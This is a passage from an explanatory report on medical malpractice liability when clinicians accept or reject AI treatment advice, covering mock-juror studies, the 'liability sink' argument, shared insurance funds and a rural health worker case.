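| Usual care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Usual care | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Yes |
| Usual care | No | Follows | Harm | No |
| Usual care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Harm | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows | Harm | Yes |
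| Unusual care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

In this table, a physician is liable only if unusual care harms the patient. The software's recommendation does not affect liability, so a physician who worries about lawsuits has a reason to use the software only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

Judging liability by the accepted standard of care can reward a physician for ignoring good advice. Suppose the usual treatment harms 10 of every 100 patients of a certain kind, and the software recommends an unusual one that harms only 4. For every 100 patients, a physician who rejects the advice injures six more than one who follows it, but is not liable for any of the ten injuries. A physician who follows it could be liable for all four. This would change only when enough physicians had adopted the better treatment to make it an accepted standard.

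In the clinics described in earlier sections, the problem is usually less severe, because the best advice tends to bring health workers closer to existing guidelines. A health worker who rejects such advice and harms a patient is in the table's second row and may well be liable. But guidelines and local habits can conflict. If most health workers in a district give antibiotics for every fever, one who follows the EDAM app and withholds them departs from usual practice. If the patient gets worse, local colleagues might testify against her. The Kenyan courts' reference to training and professional rules should help her. *Bolitho* should too, because giving antibiotics for every fever is hard to defend logically.

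### How mock jurors judge the clinician

The predictions in the table are about how judges should apply existing law, but in the United States, juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the predictions on 2,000 American adults. Each person read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended usual or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

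Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023–2024 and added German participants. German courts rely on judge-appointed medical experts, so the researchers recruited physicians as well as members of the public. The scenario was a dispute over the chemotherapy dose of a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

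| Advice and decision | Liable, according to Price and colleagues? | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care, accepted | No | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Usual care, rejected | Yes | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual care, accepted | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual care, rejected | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups were hardest on the physician who rejected advice to give usual care. When the advice was unusual, participants rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, although the table predicts liability only for the physician who accepted it. Participants seem to have judged physicians less harshly both for giving usual care and for following the software. This is reassuring for physicians who follow good but unusual advice, but it gives less reason to expect that liability will make clinicians resist bad advice.

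The evidence that the ratings were similar is weaker than it sounds. The researchers called two ratings equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points for the American participants. Yet they treated a smaller gap in that group, 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting usual care, as important. Under rules set in advance, they also excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

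The participants heard no opposing experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors, so a rating above 5 is not equivalent to a verdict. They also read about a hospital specialist. They might judge a clinical officer who had six minutes and no senior colleague more kindly, or they might think that the officer should have followed the software.

Clinicians may be able to influence these judgements by showing that they thought independently. AJMC (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had read the scan twice. In primary care, a plan that the clinician saved before seeing the software's advice might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

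### Does the clinician absorb too much blame?

In 2019, Madeleine Elish described the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine, arguing that clinicians may have to accept liability for advice whose origins they cannot examine, from systems whose design they did not choose.

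Their argument rests largely on how people sue. A patient can usually prove a claim against the clinician with the notes and an expert witness. A claim against the maker needs costly technical evidence, and the maker may argue that its software is not a product. The clinician's employer can pay, so the patient's lawyer has little reason to pursue anyone else. Even if the employer pays the whole sum, the court first has to find the clinician at fault, and that finding can damage a career. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression and anxiety, and may find it harder to learn from a mistake that nobody can explain. (Lawton, a hospital's head of clinical AI, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.)

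The argument is convincing for errors that a reasonable clinician could not have caught, but it does not excuse every clinician who follows bad advice. The clinical officer in Nairobi knew about the ulcer and should have known the risk of ibuprofen. In principle, the law already makes this distinction, because a clinician who reasonably relied on the tool is not negligent. But judges and experts may overestimate what a clinician could have checked, and without decided cases, nobody knows how often they will.

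Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that holding one person accountable protects patients. The patient knows whom to question, and the clinician has a strong reason to read the advice before acting on it. If five organisations share responsibility, each can blame the others. Japan's health ministry took this position in 2018, describing AI as a tool and leaving final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026). Surgeons in a study with 18 participants from the United States and the EU generally accepted that responsibility, Medical Economics (2025) reports, though some wanted to share it if they had followed the AI's instructions properly.

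Liability can make clinicians more careful only if they have the time and knowledge to check the software's advice. A nurse who is already rushed may respond by turning the software off, or by following all of its advice so that no one can accuse her of ignoring it. The clinic and the software's maker can often prevent more harm with less effort, because correcting a prompt once protects every later patient.

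It matters more to patients that someone answers for their care than that the clinician does. A clinic could compensate the patient and then recover a share from the software's maker. This would keep the patient's claim simple without making the clinical officer responsible for everyone else's mistakes.

### Proposals for sharing the cost

In 2020, Smith and Fotheringham proposed that clinicians and software companies pay into a shared insurance fund for injuries linked to AI. If one visit in 100,000 led to a successful claim of $12,000, the fund would need about 12 cents per visit, before running costs. That is three times the per-visit price of the model at Penda, but still small compared with the cost of a consultation. Nobody knows the real claim rate, so an insurer would have to guess at first. The fund would also need to charge more for tools with worse records, or careful makers would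 subsidise careless ones.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2023) proposes on ethical grounds that software companies should owe patients a duty of care much like a clinician's. A company that sets out to influence treatment would then find it harder to argue that the decision was someone else's. Even if the law adopted this duty, patients would still have to prove that the company had breached it.

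Lawton and colleagues also suggest changing the software so that it predicts the results of each treatment but leaves the recommendation to the clinician and patient. The clinician would then be responsible for a decision they had made themselves. This might suit an experienced doctor, but a community health worker who asked the software for help because she did not know what to do may be no better off with only predictions.

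### A junior health worker in a rural post

Suppose the woman with the ulcer had gone to a rural health post, where a community health extension worker sees 70 patients a day and the nearest doctor is hours away. The English statement calls reasonable care "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so a court that took this view should not expect the worker to have a physician's knowledge. But the worker might still be negligent if she treated a patient whom any competent extension worker would have referred. So software that encourages her to take on harder cases could increase her legal risk even if it usually gives good advice.

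English law does not lower the standard of care for someone new to a job. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), a junior doctor put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby and asked a senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had met his duty by asking for help. The extension worker can consult only the software. A sympathetic court might accept that she used the best help available, but the software cannot examine the patient and was the source of the mistake.

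Her employer would be a fairer target, because it sent her there without a supervisor and gave her the tool. But that employer may be a local authority with little money and no insurance for such claims, and if she is a volunteer, she may legally have no employer. The maker may be abroad, and a case against it would need experts the patient could not afford. A shared fund would help most here if it paid patients without requiring them to prove who was at fault.

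The extension worker may lose her job long before any court considers the case. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) said that the lack of legal answers made each AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand". An extension worker has less training than a psychiatrist and less power to defend herself. If the health post keeps only a paper register of the diagnosis and the drug, she cannot show that the software recommended ibuprofen, and the patient may never learn that it did.
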